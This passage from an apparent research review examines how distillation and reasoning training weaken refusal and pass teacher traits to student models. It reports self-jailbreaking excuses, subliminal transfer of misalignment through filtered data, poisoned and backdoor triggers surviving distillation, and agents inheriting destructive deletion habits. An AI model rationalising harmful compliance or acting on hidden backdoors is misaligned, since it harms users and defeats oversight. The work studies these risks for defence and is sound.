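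In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) tracked the refusal signal through whole traces. In poorly aligned models, including R1 students, a probe showed the signal rising, levelling off at about the same height as in safer models, then dropping sharply at the tokens that close the trace. The researchers linked this drop to a small number of attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Switching off 3% of these heads reduced attack success rates to below 10%.

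The probe may detect harmful topics as well as refusal, because Yin and colleagues trained it on refusals of harmful requests and on normal replies from everyday chats. The intervention on the attention heads is stronger evidence because it changed the models' answers.

### Reasoning that makes excuses

A reasoning trace also lets a model justify complying. Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, describe a model that was asked for a plan to steal customers' credit card data from a shop. The model recognized the problem in its trace, but it then supposed, without any evidence in the request, that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defenses, and it went on to help.

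Yong and Bach compared reasoning models with their starting models on the StrongREJECT benchmark, judging only the final answers. Attacks succeeded less than 5% of the time on the starting models and 60% to 95% of the time on the reasoning models. In 20% to 60% of the successful attacks, depending on the model, the reasoning trace contained at least one excuse for complying. When asked directly, the reasoning models still classified 95% to 99% of the prompts as unsafe, which is further evidence that they had not forgotten what is harmful.

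Yong and Bach's main test case was s1.1-7B, a version of the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned on 1,000 science and mathematics reasoning examples. They searched that training data for common excuses, such as "maybe the user" and "hypothetical", and found none, so the model had not simply copied them.

To test whether the excuses matter, researchers paused the model after an excuse and had it rewrite that sentence until the excuse was gone, leaving everything before it unchanged. They measured the model's activations along two directions, one for compliance and one for how harmful the request seemed. The original sentences raised the compliance score by 3.1 and lowered perceived harmfulness by 2.9, while the rewritten ones changed neither by more than 0.2. In a separate test, artificially raising perceived harmfulness after an excuse made the model refuse more often.

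These experiments show that excuses can push a model toward complying. But Yong and Bach ran them on one model, and across the wider set of models, 40% to 80% of successful attacks involved no excuse. Yong and Bach also fixed each trace at 500 tokens, which may have cut off some traces before the model could reconsider.

The style of the reasoning in the training data can also matter. Yan and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini produce two versions of solutions to GSM8K problems, one with shortcuts, such as looking for confirmation of a first idea without checking it, and one without. Training on the version with shortcuts raised the share of harmful responses in all eight models, by about 15 points on average. The version without shortcuts raised it by about 2 points on average, though it lowered it in five of the models. For Qwen3-4B, the share rose by 22 points with shortcuts and fell by 6 without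 them.

All of this data was harmless mathematics, so a teacher's habits of reasoning could affect a student's safety even when no trace mentions anything dangerous. But shortcuts can't be the only cause, because harmful responses from Mixtral-8x7B rose by 29 points even without them.

### A stronger habit of following instructions

Almost every example in a reasoning dataset is a request followed by an attempt to fulfill it. Training on thousands of these may teach a model to attempt any request, including harmful ones.

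Yong and Bach found signs that, after reasoning training, s1.1-7B was already shifted toward complying with harmful prompts before it wrote any excuses in its trace. At the last token of these prompts, its compliance score was strongly positive, whereas its starting model's score was strongly negative.

Cao and colleagues' results also fit this explanation. Training on the general instruction sets Alpaca and Dolly raised compliance with harmful requests by a median of 22 points each, and a set of coding instructions raised it by 15 points. School mathematics and medical exam questions mostly had little effect. If learning to follow varied instructions is what weakens refusal, the general part of DeepSeek's data, such as writing and role-play, could have weakened it more than the mathematics did. Nobody has tested this by retraining the R1 students without the general data.

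In *THINKSAFE*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) similarly suggest that the habit of following instructions masks safety knowledge that a model still has. They tell the model that a prompt is harmful and that it should refuse, then collect the safe reasoning it writes. This shows that the model can still reason about safety, but it is weak evidence that following instructions masks this knowledge, because a model that follows every instruction would also follow an instruction to refuse.

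A general habit of complying should also reduce over-refusal, but the 70B R1 student refused no fewer harmless requests than Llama 3.3.

### When reasoning improves safety

Learning to reason does not have to make a model less safe. The three safest of the 32 open models that Li and colleagues tested were all reasoning models: GPT-OSS-20B, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking. Li and colleagues suggest that reasoning gives a model a chance to detect a problem and change course. But the models differ in developer, size and training data, so the ranking can't show that reasoning made these three safer.

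Safety training is probably part of the explanation. According to Yamaguchi and colleagues, OpenAI trained GPT-OSS-20B with deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to recall safety rules and apply them in its reasoning trace. This method starts with SFT on examples of such reasoning, then uses reinforcement learning with a judge that takes safety into account. The researchers measured an average compliance score of 0.23 for GPT-OSS-20B, compared with 0.62 and 0.65 for the two R1 students.

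In a better-controlled comparison, Yong and Bach retrained s1.1-7B from the same starting model on the same 1,000 reasoning examples, but added as few as 50 examples of reasoning about safety. The new model refused more than 95% of harmful requests and did as well as the original s1.1-7B on reasoning tests. Reasoning training therefore weakened refusal in this model only when it was done without safety examples.

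### Has anyone separated the causes?

The causes can operate together, but they predict different results:

| Cause | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Forgetting what is harmful | The student can't tell harmful requests from harmless ones |
| Shallow safety | Even a trace with neutral content weakens refusal |
| Shifted refusal direction | Holding the direction in place during training protects refusal |
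| Excuses in the trace | Removing the excuses restores refusal, even if the rest of the trace stays |
| Instruction-following habit | Refusal stays weak without a trace, and over-refusal falls too |

The evidence contradicts the first prediction. A narrower kind of forgetting remains plausible, in which the model still recognizes harm but no longer responds by refusing. This is hard to distinguish from a shifted refusal direction, and the two may be the same change.

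Running the same model with reasoning on and off separates the effect of writing a trace from the effect of changed weights. Yan and colleagues did this with four Qwen3 models. All four gave harmful responses more often with reasoning on, with the rate rising from 7.6% to 23.1% in Qwen3-32B and from 15.4% to 22.9% in Qwen3-4B. The weights were identical in both modes, so forgetting can't explain the difference. Shallow safety and excuses could each explain it, because turning reasoning off removes both the unfamiliar opening and the excuses.

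Yong and Bach's rewriting experiment comes closest to telling those two apart, since it removed the excuse but kept the earlier part of the trace. However, they reported how the model's activations changed, not whether it then refused. About 37% of the safe responses from their safer version of s1.1-7B still had excuses in the trace. That model was less inclined to comply overall, and the excuses no longer led it to comply. Excuses may therefore weaken refusal mostly in models that already lean toward complying.

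Studies also disagree about when refusal weakens during reasoning. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that the first sentence often determines the outcome in R1-Distill-Llama-8B, while Yin and colleagues found that the refusal signal in R1 students stays high until the trace ends. An early sentence could cause a drop that appears only later, but neither team tested this.

None of these studies tests all five causes on one student that could refuse before distillation. Llama 3.3 70B and its R1 student would suit such a test because both are public and researchers have already measured the difference in their refusals.

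## Do students inherit their teacher's flaws?

Harmless training data can weaken a student's refusals even when nothing is wrong with the teacher. But teachers also have flaws, such as social bias, political censorship or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Some flaws are visible in the text the student learns from, so a developer could look for them and remove them. Others can reach the student through text in which neither people nor filters detect a problem.

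### Flaws visible in the text

Researchers have measured one visible flaw, R1's political censorship, in both teacher and students. For *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected 10,030 questions that R1 censors but that three other models did not flag as harmful. R1 skipped its reasoning trace and gave a stock answer favorable to China in 97.3% of cases, and refused in the rest.

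DeepSeek's six students inherited almost none of R1's censorship. They censored 15 to 30 of the 10,030 questions (0.15% to 0.30%), probably because DeepSeek trained them mostly on mathematics and code, where R1 has little to censor. Some trace of the censorship may remain, though. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) lists topics that the 70B student describes as off limits, including Chinese government policy and anything that could damage China's image.

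A few examples are enough to pass the censorship on. Naseh and colleagues fine-tuned the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 reasoning examples plus 30 of R1's censored answers about Taiwan. The student then censored 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan and also censored more questions on other political topics. Its scores on mathematics and science tests hardly changed, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the problem. Ten examples with the same fixed refusal produced a higher censorship rate than R1's 30 answers, at 98.5%.

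A student can even show a flaw more often than its teacher. In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025), 25 poisoned examples, 0.25% of the training data, led a teacher to give biased responses 69.4% of the time, and its student gave them 76.9% of the time. *Residual-as-Teacher* (2026) points out that a student that imitates its teacher's systematic errors can keep them however much of the teacher's output it trains on.

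Removing a bias from the teacher doesn't guarantee an unbiased student. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025) studied teachers trained not to rely on spurious correlations, which are patterns that fit the training data but aren't a sound basis for an answer. Their smaller students relied on these patterns more than the teachers did.

### Subliminal learning

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, Truthful AI and other institutions found that a student can pick up a teacher's trait from data that has no visible connection to that trait. They called this subliminal learning and published the work in Nature as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2026).

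In their main experiment, they instructed GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love owls, and then had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any output not in the right format, kept 10,000 of the remaining number sequences, and trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on them. They asked this student for its favorite animal in 50 different ways. It chose owls more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before training. Numbers from a teacher without the owl instruction had no such effect. The experiment also worked for the other nine animals and trees they tried.

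The same method can transmit much worse traits. Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to write insecure code, which earlier research had shown can make a model give hostile or dangerous answers on unrelated subjects. They had this teacher write number sequences and removed any that contained one of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A copy of GPT-4.1 trained on the remaining sequences gave misaligned answers to almost 10% of neutral questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Students of two well-behaved control teachers gave such answers less than 1% of the time.

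Reasoning traces had a similar effect, and this result matters more for ordinary distillation. The insecure-code teacher solved school mathematics problems step by step. The researchers dropped wrong answers and anything a judge model flagged as suspicious, which removed 56% of the teacher's output. About 8% of the student's answers to neutral questions were still misaligned, including some that recommended murder.

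Several tests make it unlikely that the filters missed some subtle reference to the trait. A model asked to identify the hidden trait from the data did no better than chance. Putting the same examples in a model's prompt, instead of training on them, never changed its favorite animal. Most importantly, the effect usually disappeared when teacher and student came from different starting models, although any capable model should be able to read a hidden reference to owls. The one exception was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly share the same initial weights.

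The effect is uneven even between identical models. Qwen2.5-7B passed on preferences for cats and eagles to copies of itself, but not for kangaroos or leopards, and Cloud and colleagues don't know why.

### Why a shared starting point helps

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that explains how unrelated data can carry a trait. Suppose that teacher and student start with the same weights, $\theta_0$. The teacher takes one small training step that reduces some loss $L_T$, for example one that is low when a model prefers owls:

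$$\theta_T = \theta_0 + \varepsilon \, \Delta\theta_T, \qquad \Delta\theta_T = -\nabla L_T(\theta_0)$$

The student then takes one small step, $\Delta\theta_S$, toward matching the teacher's outputs on arbitrary inputs, such as lists of numbers. The theorem guarantees that this step also reduces $L_T$ for the student, except in one case described below.

The proof is easiest to follow for squared error. Let $J(x)$ describe how a model's outputs on input $x$ respond to small changes in its weights. After the teacher's step, its outputs differ from the student's by about $\varepsilon J(x) \Delta\theta_T$. The student's step to close this gap, leaving out a constant factor, is the average of $\varepsilon J(x)^\top J(x) \Delta\theta_T$ over the inputs. Multiplying it by the teacher's direction gives

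$$\Delta\theta_S \cdot \Delta\theta_T \approx \varepsilon \, \mathbb{E}_x \left\| J(x) \, \Delta\theta_T \right\|^2 \ge 0$$

A squared length can't be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's step. If the product is exactly zero, the teacher's new trait has no effect on the outputs the student copies. Otherwise the student moves partly in the teacher's direction, and a small enough step lowers $L_T$.

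A made-up model with two weights shows how a student can inherit a preference from unrelated data. The model's preference for owls is $w_1 + w_2$, its answer to a number prompt is $w_1$, and both weights start at 0. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises both weights by 0.1, so its owl preference becomes 0.2 and its number answer becomes 0.1. Training a student with the same starting weights to match only the number answer raises its $w_1$ to 0.1. Its owl preference therefore also rises to 0.1, although its training data contained nothing about owls.

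If the student starts with different weights from the teacher, the weights it uses to produce numbers may be unrelated to owls. The proof then fails, because the two models differ mainly in where they started. The student's training step is almost the same as it would be if the teacher had never acquired the trait.

The theorem gives the direction of the change but not its size, so it can't be used to predict whether the student's preference for owls will rise from 12% to 13% or to 60%. It also covers only a single small training step toward the teacher's full outputs, while the experiments used many steps on filtered samples of text. And it assumes that the teacher and student start with the same weights, which is impossible in much distillation because the student is smaller than the teacher. The theorem fits better when a developer trains a model on text from another version of the same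 model.

### Two opposed teachers

*Imprinting* examines whether a trait can also pass between model families through the kind of data that developers actually use. Tang and Yen made two opposed teachers from Qwen3-32B, using 22 short scenarios with two possible endings each. In one scenario, a change carries a two percent chance of injury. The harm-avoiding teacher learned to delay the change until the risk was gone, and the harm-accepting teacher learned to go ahead. On ManagerBench, the test of workplace decisions, the harm-avoiding teacher scored 56.3% on harm avoidance and the harm-accepting teacher scored 24.9%, compared with 50.6% for the unaltered model. The teachers' scores on general knowledge and reasoning did not change significantly.

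All three teachers then answered the same science and technology questions. Tang and Yen kept a question only if every version of the teacher had answered it correctly at least once, and used one correct answer from each. This produced three training sets with identical questions, correct answers, and no harmful requests or refusals. They trained three smaller models on each set, all of which could already follow instructions. The table shows the students' harm avoidance:

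| Student | Before distillation | Harm-accepting teacher | Unaltered teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3% | 31.0% | 45.6% | 58.7% |
| Ministral-8B | 14.0% | 18.9% | 25.1% | 34.2% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 24.1% | 28.1% | 44.7% | 51.5% |

The students ranked in the same order as their teachers in every row, even though Ministral and Granite come from different developers than the teacher. The largest gap between students of the two opposed teachers was 27.7 points, for Qwen2.5-7B. Tang and Yen repeated the training twice with different random seeds and found gaps of 18.7 and 23.2 points. The effect is robust, but the best-known figures, 31% and 59%, come from the run with the widest gap.

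None of the students became significantly less harm-avoidant than its own starting model, and Ministral-8B became more harm-avoidant even with the harm-accepting teacher. Mostly, students of the harm-accepting teacher missed an improvement that the unaltered teacher would have given them. A developer who checked only whether distillation had made these three students less safe could have approved them all.

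In one scenario, an AI that manages delivery vans can halve delivery times by accepting a 5% chance of minor injuries to pedestrians. Two Granite students listed much the same benefits and risks, but the student of the harm-accepting teacher chose the faster routes, partly because other companies had done the same, while the student of the harm-avoiding teacher kept the safe ones.

Some of the extra harm avoidance was general caution. In control scenarios where only property was at risk, Qwen2.5-7B chose the practical option 93.5% of the time before distillation from the harm-avoiding teacher and 85.4% after.

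The effect was weaker when Tang and Yen repeated the experiment with teachers made from Mistral-Small-3.2-24B. The gap between students of the two opposed teachers was 13.6 points for Qwen2.5-7B, 6.0 for Ministral-8B and 0.3 for Granite-4.1-8B. The teachers were nearly as far apart as the Qwen3 pair, at 26.8 points compared with 31.4, so a smaller difference between teachers probably doesn't explain the weaker effect. Tang and Yen did not isolate the cause.

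The choice of teacher had no consistent effect on refusal. On HarmBench, Qwen2.5-7B complied with 12.5% of harmful requests before distillation and with 20.5% to 22.0% afterward, whichever Qwen3 teacher it learned from. But the teachers hardly differed in their own refusals, so this result does not rule out that students can inherit refusal habits.

### Where is the signal?

Tang and Yen looked for the source of the effect in individual tokens. At each position in a response, they gave the two opposed teachers the preceding text and recorded each teacher's most likely next token. They counted the token in the response as a divergence token if it matched the top prediction of the teacher that generated the response but not that of the other teacher.

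Only about 2% of positions were divergence tokens. The most frequent were ordinary words, punctuation and formatting marks, not words about harm or safety. For example, "how" was a divergence token in 35% of its appearances in the harm-accepting teacher's responses, but never in the harm-avoiding teacher's.

They then retrained two of the students without learning from the divergence tokens. The gap between students of the opposed teachers shrank from 27.7 to 19.6 points for Qwen2.5-7B and from 23.5 to 9.5 for Granite. Leaving out the same number of other tokens, chosen at random, did not shrink the gap nearly as much. Divergence tokens therefore carry a disproportionate share of the signal, but not all of it. In earlier experiments with number sequences, Schrodi and colleagues had removed most of the transfer by leaving out these tokens.

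Tang and Yen found that having another model rewrite the teacher's answers did not erase the signal. They tested three rewriters with all three students, and in all nine combinations the student of the harm-avoiding teacher remained significantly more harm-avoidant than the student of the harm-accepting one. After Qwen2.5-7B rewrote the answers, 63% to 66% of the words at divergence positions were still divergence tokens.

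The model that rewrites a teacher's answers can also influence the student. After Ministral-8B rewrote the answers, Qwen2.5-7B's harm avoidance fell with every teacher, by 27 points with the harm-accepting one and by 10 points even with the harm-avoiding one. Ministral-8B had the lowest harm avoidance of the three rewriters, so it may have passed on some of its own disposition.

The signal doesn't require text from the teacher. In an on-policy version, the students wrote all the answers and the Qwen3 teachers only scored them. Averaged over three runs, harm avoidance for Qwen2.5-7B was 28.4% with the harm-accepting teacher and 35.8% with the harm-avoiding one. For Granite, the figures were 33.4% and 42.5%. These gaps are smaller than with response distillation. Most of the difference comes from the harm-accepting teacher, since students of the harm-avoiding teacher scored about the same as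 students of the unaltered one.

Transfer between model families seems to conflict with subliminal learning, which usually requires the teacher and student to start from the same model. One possible explanation is that worked answers, unlike numbers, can differ in emphasis or argument. Those differences could mean the same thing to any model, even if they are too small for a filter or a human reader to detect.

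### Repair after distillation

Tang and Yen tried three ways to undo the harm-accepting teacher's influence:

- **Safety SFT** trained the student on 5,000 responses from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset.
- **General DPO** used pairs of answers to the same prompts, with the safer answer preferred.
- **Targeted DPO** used 5,000 pairs about workplace decisions like those in ManagerBench.

They applied each method to students of the harm-accepting teacher and, for comparison, to students of the unaltered one:

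| Student | Repair | Harm avoidance, unaltered teacher | Harm avoidance, harm-accepting teacher | HarmBench compliance, harm-accepting teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 45.6% | 31.0% | 20.5% |
| | Safety SFT | 3.1% | 3.5% | 60.0% |
| | General DPO | 52.1% | 39.3% | 4.0% |
| | Targeted DPO | 54.0% | 38.9% | 22.0% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | None | 44.7% | 28.1% | 7.0% |
| | Safety SFT | 7.6% | 4.1% | 61.0% |
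| | General DPO | 72.5% | 65.5% | 0.5% |
| | Targeted DPO | 62.6% | 55.0% | 6.0% |

Both kinds of DPO raised harm avoidance in every student. General DPO also made the students refuse more harmful requests, while targeted DPO barely changed their refusals. Neither method removed the difference between students of different teachers, but for Granite, DPO had a larger effect than the choice of teacher. After general DPO, the student of the harm-accepting teacher was far more harm-avoidant than a student of the unaltered teacher that had not received DPO.

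Safety SFT almost eliminated harm avoidance and made the students much more willing to comply with harmful requests. It also cut Granite's accuracy on held-out questions from 64% to 37%. The data may partly explain this, because SFT trains a student to copy the example answers, including their flaws, while DPO only trains it to prefer the better of two answers. But the peak learning rate for SFT was also 20 times that for DPO, so the result is a warning only about this training setup.

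Another option is to mix data from two teachers before distillation. When Tang and Yen replaced half of the harm-accepting teacher's answers with the unaltered teacher's, harm avoidance in Qwen2.5-7B rose from 31.0% to 47.4%, about the same as with the unaltered teacher's data alone. Granite required replacing 75% of the answers.

### Agents that learn to delete

An agent is a model that carries out tasks with tools, such as commands that read or delete files. An inherited flaw could do more damage in an agent because the agent's choices take effect directly. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 150 tasks where deletion was the right response, which gave it a habit of deleting things. This teacher then wrote 400 short plans for harmless jobs, such as listing files or preparing reports. The researchers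 discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or contained a word such as "delete", "purge" or "clean", and trained a fresh copy of the Llama model on the rest.

They tested the student on 100 ambiguous tasks, such as handling an account with unusual login activity, where an agent could either delete something or take a milder step. They also built an environment where the agent could investigate before acting and its commands took effect. Two control students learned from teachers without the deletion habit. One of these teachers had trained on random harmless tasks, and the other on the original 150 tasks with every destructive action replaced by a reversible one.

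| Model | Destructive choice first, plan only | Destructive choice first, with execution | Runs that ended in destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama before distillation | 1.2% | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Student, random-task teacher | 16.4% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Student, reversible-action teacher | 6.9% | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Student, deleting teacher | 35.5% | 24.9% | 33.9% |

The controls show that part of the increase did not come from a deletion habit. All the fine-tuned teachers wrote very short plans, and their students learned to commit immediately to an action, which was sometimes destructive. With execution, the agents could investigate first. The control students then made destructive choices about as rarely as the original model, but the student of the deleting teacher still made them on a quarter of tasks. The results with execution are therefore better evidence that the habit itself passed from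 teacher to student.

The size of the effect is very uncertain. Three training runs with the deleting teacher produced rates of 8.8%, 37.8% and 59.8% on the plan-only test. On tasks that explicitly forbade destruction, nearly all students broke the rule at most 3% of the time. The inherited habit mainly affected what students did when nobody had given them clear instructions.

Stricter filtering did not help. Dang and colleagues had a second model check the 1,200 filtered plans from the runs with the deleting teacher for any hint of destruction, and it removed only one. Students trained on the remaining plans had an average destructive rate of 41.8%, up from 35.5%. In the run that lost this plan, the rate rose from 8.8% to 27.8%. Such a large change after removing one plan suggests that much of the variation between runs is due to chance.

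Filtering may itself create a signal. The word filter discarded between 39% and 84% of the deleting teacher's plans, depending on the run, and left none for some of the 60 jobs. Which jobs remain could reveal something about the teacher, and a filter that checks one plan at a time can't detect that. This can't be the whole explanation, because for larger models the filter kept most of the data and the habit was still transmitted. Dang and colleagues could not identify how the habit was transmitted.

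### Teachers with weakened refusal

Tang and Yen's teachers differed in their decisions but not in their refusals. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* tested refusal directly. To suppress the teachers' refusal to different degrees, the researchers subtracted the refusal direction from the activations of Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct while the models answered harmless prompts. They then trained a fresh copy of each model on the answers and tested each copy on 100 harmful prompts from JailbreakBench.

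To measure how much of the damage reached the student, they divided the student's rise in attack success rate by the teacher's:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{student}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{control student}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{teacher}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{unaltered teacher}}}$$

The control student learned from the unaltered teacher's answers to the same prompts. A ratio of 0 means that the student inherited none of the damage, and 1 means that it inherited all of it. With the strongest suppression, the Qwen teacher's attack success rate rose from 4% to 92%. The student's rate was 60%, compared with 6% for the control student, so the ratio is (60 − 6) / (92 − 4) = 0.61.

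| Suppression strength | Llama teacher | Qwen teacher | Llama student | Qwen student | Llama ratio | Qwen ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 4% | 2% | 6% | – | – |
| 0.10 | 14% | 23% | 1% | 12% | −0.08 | 0.32 |
| 0.15 | 45% | 59% | 5% | 25% | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| 0.20 | 94% | 83% | 25% | 41% | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| 0.25 | 97% | 92% | 33% | 60% | 0.32 | 0.61 |

The Llama student stayed almost as safe as its control until the teacher had lost nearly all its refusal behavior. The Qwen student gradually became less safe, and even a mildly damaged teacher affected it. A developer therefore can't assume that a slightly unsafe teacher is harmless just because that was true for another model.

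The ratios are rough, because each rate comes from only 100 prompts. At the strongest setting, 19% of the Llama teacher's outputs were incoherent. The study has no control teacher disturbed in a random direction, so some of the students' drop in refusals could come from learning from a disrupted model rather than from one that doesn't refuse. The filter removed only repetitive or failed responses, so the remaining answers may have lacked warnings that a normal model would include, which would have made part of the flaw visible in the text.

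### From altered teachers to ordinary ones

Researchers deliberately create teachers that differ in a single trait so that they can attribute a difference between students to that trait, but they also choose how strong the trait is. The deleting teacher chose deletion in more than 80% of tasks meant to elicit it, and few developers would knowingly distill from such a model. The experiments therefore show that traits can pass through clean-looking data, but not how much an ordinary teacher passes on.

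R1 is an ordinary teacher with a strong tendency to censor, but DeepSeek's distilled students showed almost none of it. None of them shares R1's initial weights, so one would not expect subliminal learning to transfer much of it.

Tang and Yen's data also include students of two ordinary teachers, the unaltered Qwen3-32B and the unaltered Mistral-Small-3.2-24B. Their harm avoidance was 50.6% and 36.8%. Here is what each did to the three students:

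| Student | Before distillation | Unaltered Qwen3 teacher | Unaltered Mistral teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3% | 45.6% | 26.6% |
| Ministral-8B | 14.0% | 25.1% | 11.3% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 24.1% | 44.7% | 31.0% |

Students of the Qwen3 teacher were 14 to 19 points more harm-avoidant than students of the Mistral teacher, a difference comparable to the effect of deliberately altering a teacher. But the two teachers also differ in writing style, ability and other ways, any of which could have caused the gap. Students also did not always move toward their teacher's score. Qwen2.5-7B fell to 26.6% after learning from the Mistral teacher, even though that teacher was slightly more harm-avoidant than Qwen2.5-7B had been before training.

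Ordinary training can also change a teacher's disposition by accident. In a pilot experiment, Tang and Yen trained a model to agree or disagree with statements that had nothing to do with safety or personality. When the model had to answer without reasoning first, it accepted the harm in 65% of high-harm scenarios, up from 47%. A developer who tested only the teacher's refusals would not find a change like this.

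## Why do some teacher traits pass to the student while others are lost?

How strongly a teacher shows a trait doesn't predict whether its students will inherit it. In Tang and Yen's experiments, students picked up a teacher's attitude to risk from correct answers to science questions. R1's political censorship was much easier to see, but DeepSeek's students hardly inherited it.

Much of the difference may come from the prompts used to generate the training data. A trait that affects all of a teacher's answers will affect any dataset the teacher writes. Refusal appears only on certain prompts, and a dataset without those prompts may contain no examples of it.

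### What the training data leaves open

In response distillation, the loss has one term for each prompt in the dataset and none for any other prompt. Two students that respond identically to the dataset's prompts therefore have the same loss, however differently they respond to other prompts.

Take an invented dataset of three prompts and two possible students. The table shows the probability that each student gives to the teacher's response:

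| Prompt | Teacher's response | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is 7 × 8? | 56 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Which mammal lays eggs? | The platypus | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| What is French for "bread"? | *Pain* | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| How do I break into my neighbor's house? (not in the dataset) | A refusal | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Both students have a loss of −ln 0.90 − ln 0.80 − ln 0.90 = 0.43, although A nearly always refuses to help the burglar and B nearly always helps. Logit distillation has the same limitation, since it also compares student and teacher only on the prompts in the dataset. Adding the burglary prompt and the teacher's refusal to the dataset would raise A's loss by 0.05 and B's by 3.00, and training would then push B toward refusing.

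If the training data contains no harmful requests, a student that refuses them and a student that complies can have the same loss. Training can still change refusal, because a student uses the same weights for every prompt. An update that improves its French can also change how it responds to a request for help with a burglary. The result depends on these side effects and on where the student starts. An instruction-tuned student starts out likely to refuse and can drift toward complying, which is how harmless reasoning data can weaken refusal. A student with only pretraining starts out more likely to comply, and no example in the dataset directly teaches it to refuse.

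### Traits that affect every answer

A broad trait changes what the teacher writes on ordinary prompts too. The divergence tokens Tang and Yen found amount to roughly ten places in a 500-token answer, and such small differences can add up over thousands of answers.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) proposes a mechanism for how traits pass to the student. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations to produce a trait, such as a love of owls. They add the same numbers whatever the prompt, so the vector can influence every answer. Students trained on a steered teacher's text developed a similar shift in their own activations, even when they didn't visibly adopt the trait.

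The choice of prompts still affects how much of a broad trait passes to the student. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to give harmful responses about medicine or sports, then trained fresh copies of the original model on these teachers' answers to harmless prompts. The teachers gave misaligned responses to 83.3% of test prompts, compared with 6.7% for the original model. Students reached 57.6% when the training prompts covered a wide range of everyday topics, but only 25.6% when the prompts were mathematics problems, even though there were about six times as many mathematics prompts. A tendency toward bad advice presumably has fewer chances to affect the wording of a mathematics solution.

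The training method also mattered. On the everyday prompts, logit distillation raised the students' rate to 71.5% and on-policy distillation to 67.2%.

### A planted refusal and a planted skill

Mansurov and colleagues compared a broad trait with a conditional one in the same setup. They trained some teachers on the questions from a science test, and others to refuse any request that contained a planted cue but behave normally otherwise. Researchers call such hidden, cue-dependent behavior a backdoor.

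The teachers were two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-4B. Each taught a fresh copy of itself and a smaller model from the same family (Qwen3-0.6B or Gemma-2B). Each teacher continued lists of numbers and answered questions from Dolly, a public instruction dataset. For each kind of prompt, one set of students trained on the teacher's text and another on its probabilities, which makes four channels. Each channel used 3,000 examples, with no test questions and no demonstrations of the planted refusal.

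These are the averages for the four students, with refusal rates for the cue that transferred best:

| Training | GPQA accuracy | ARC-Challenge accuracy | Refusals when the cue is present |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before distillation) | 26.3% | 72.7% | 0.8% |
| Text, number lists | 29.4% | 75.1% | 1.1% |
| Text, Dolly | 31.1% | 75.9% | 1.1% |
| Probabilities, number lists | 28.2% | 74.7% | 5.0% |
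| Probabilities, Dolly | 31.1% | 75.2% | 57.5% |

GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions, and ARC-Challenge is an easier science test. Average scores on both rose through every channel, including lists of numbers.

The planted refusal behaved very differently. The teachers refused at least 99% of requests containing its cue, but no student trained on their text refused more than 3%. Students trained on the teachers' probabilities over the Dolly dataset refused 19.0% to 85.5%. Gemma-4B had the highest rate, and it refused only about 4% of the same requests without the cue, so it had learned to tie refusal to the cue. However, this cue was designed to survive distillation. With three other cues, the same training method produced refusal rates of 6.5% to 46.0%.

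*Pay Attention to the Triggers* (De Muri, Vero et al., 2025) likewise found that existing backdoors mostly do not survive distillation on harmless data, though some can.

The teacher's probabilities can carry more of a conditional trait than its sampled answers because they include responses that the teacher could have given but didn't. Suppose that planting the refusal raises the chance that an ordinary answer opens with "I'm sorry" from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. A set of 3,000 sampled answers would then contain about three such openings, too few to teach the student much. In logit distillation, the higher probability is part of the training target in all 3,000 examples.

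The teacher always refused with the same sentence, but none of the students reproduced it exactly, so they had not simply memorized it. They refused in their own words, and some made up a reason. One student declined to list countries to visit on the grounds that the cue, a five-digit number, was a mistyped year. A developer could easily mistake refusals like this for normal handling of a faulty request.

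### How strong is the contrast?

The evidence that the planted refusal rarely passes through text is consistent across all four students and all four cues. The evidence that test knowledge passes through number lists is weaker, especially on GPQA.

To separate the teacher's test knowledge from the general effects of extra training, Mansurov and colleagues also distilled Qwen3-0.6B from an ordinary Qwen3-1.7B that had never trained on the tests. These are the results for students trained on text:

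| Test and training text | Before distillation | Ordinary teacher | Test-trained teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, number lists | 26.3% | 28.3% | 29.8% |
| GPQA, Dolly | 26.3% | 26.3% | 31.3% |
| ARC-Challenge, number lists | 50.0% | 47.4% | 56.3% |
| ARC-Challenge, Dolly | 50.0% | 49.2% | 57.3% |

Number lists from the ordinary teacher produced more than half of the GPQA gain. The remaining 1.5 points equal three of the 198 questions, which could easily be chance. The ARC-Challenge gap of almost nine points is much better evidence that something specific to the teacher passed to the student.

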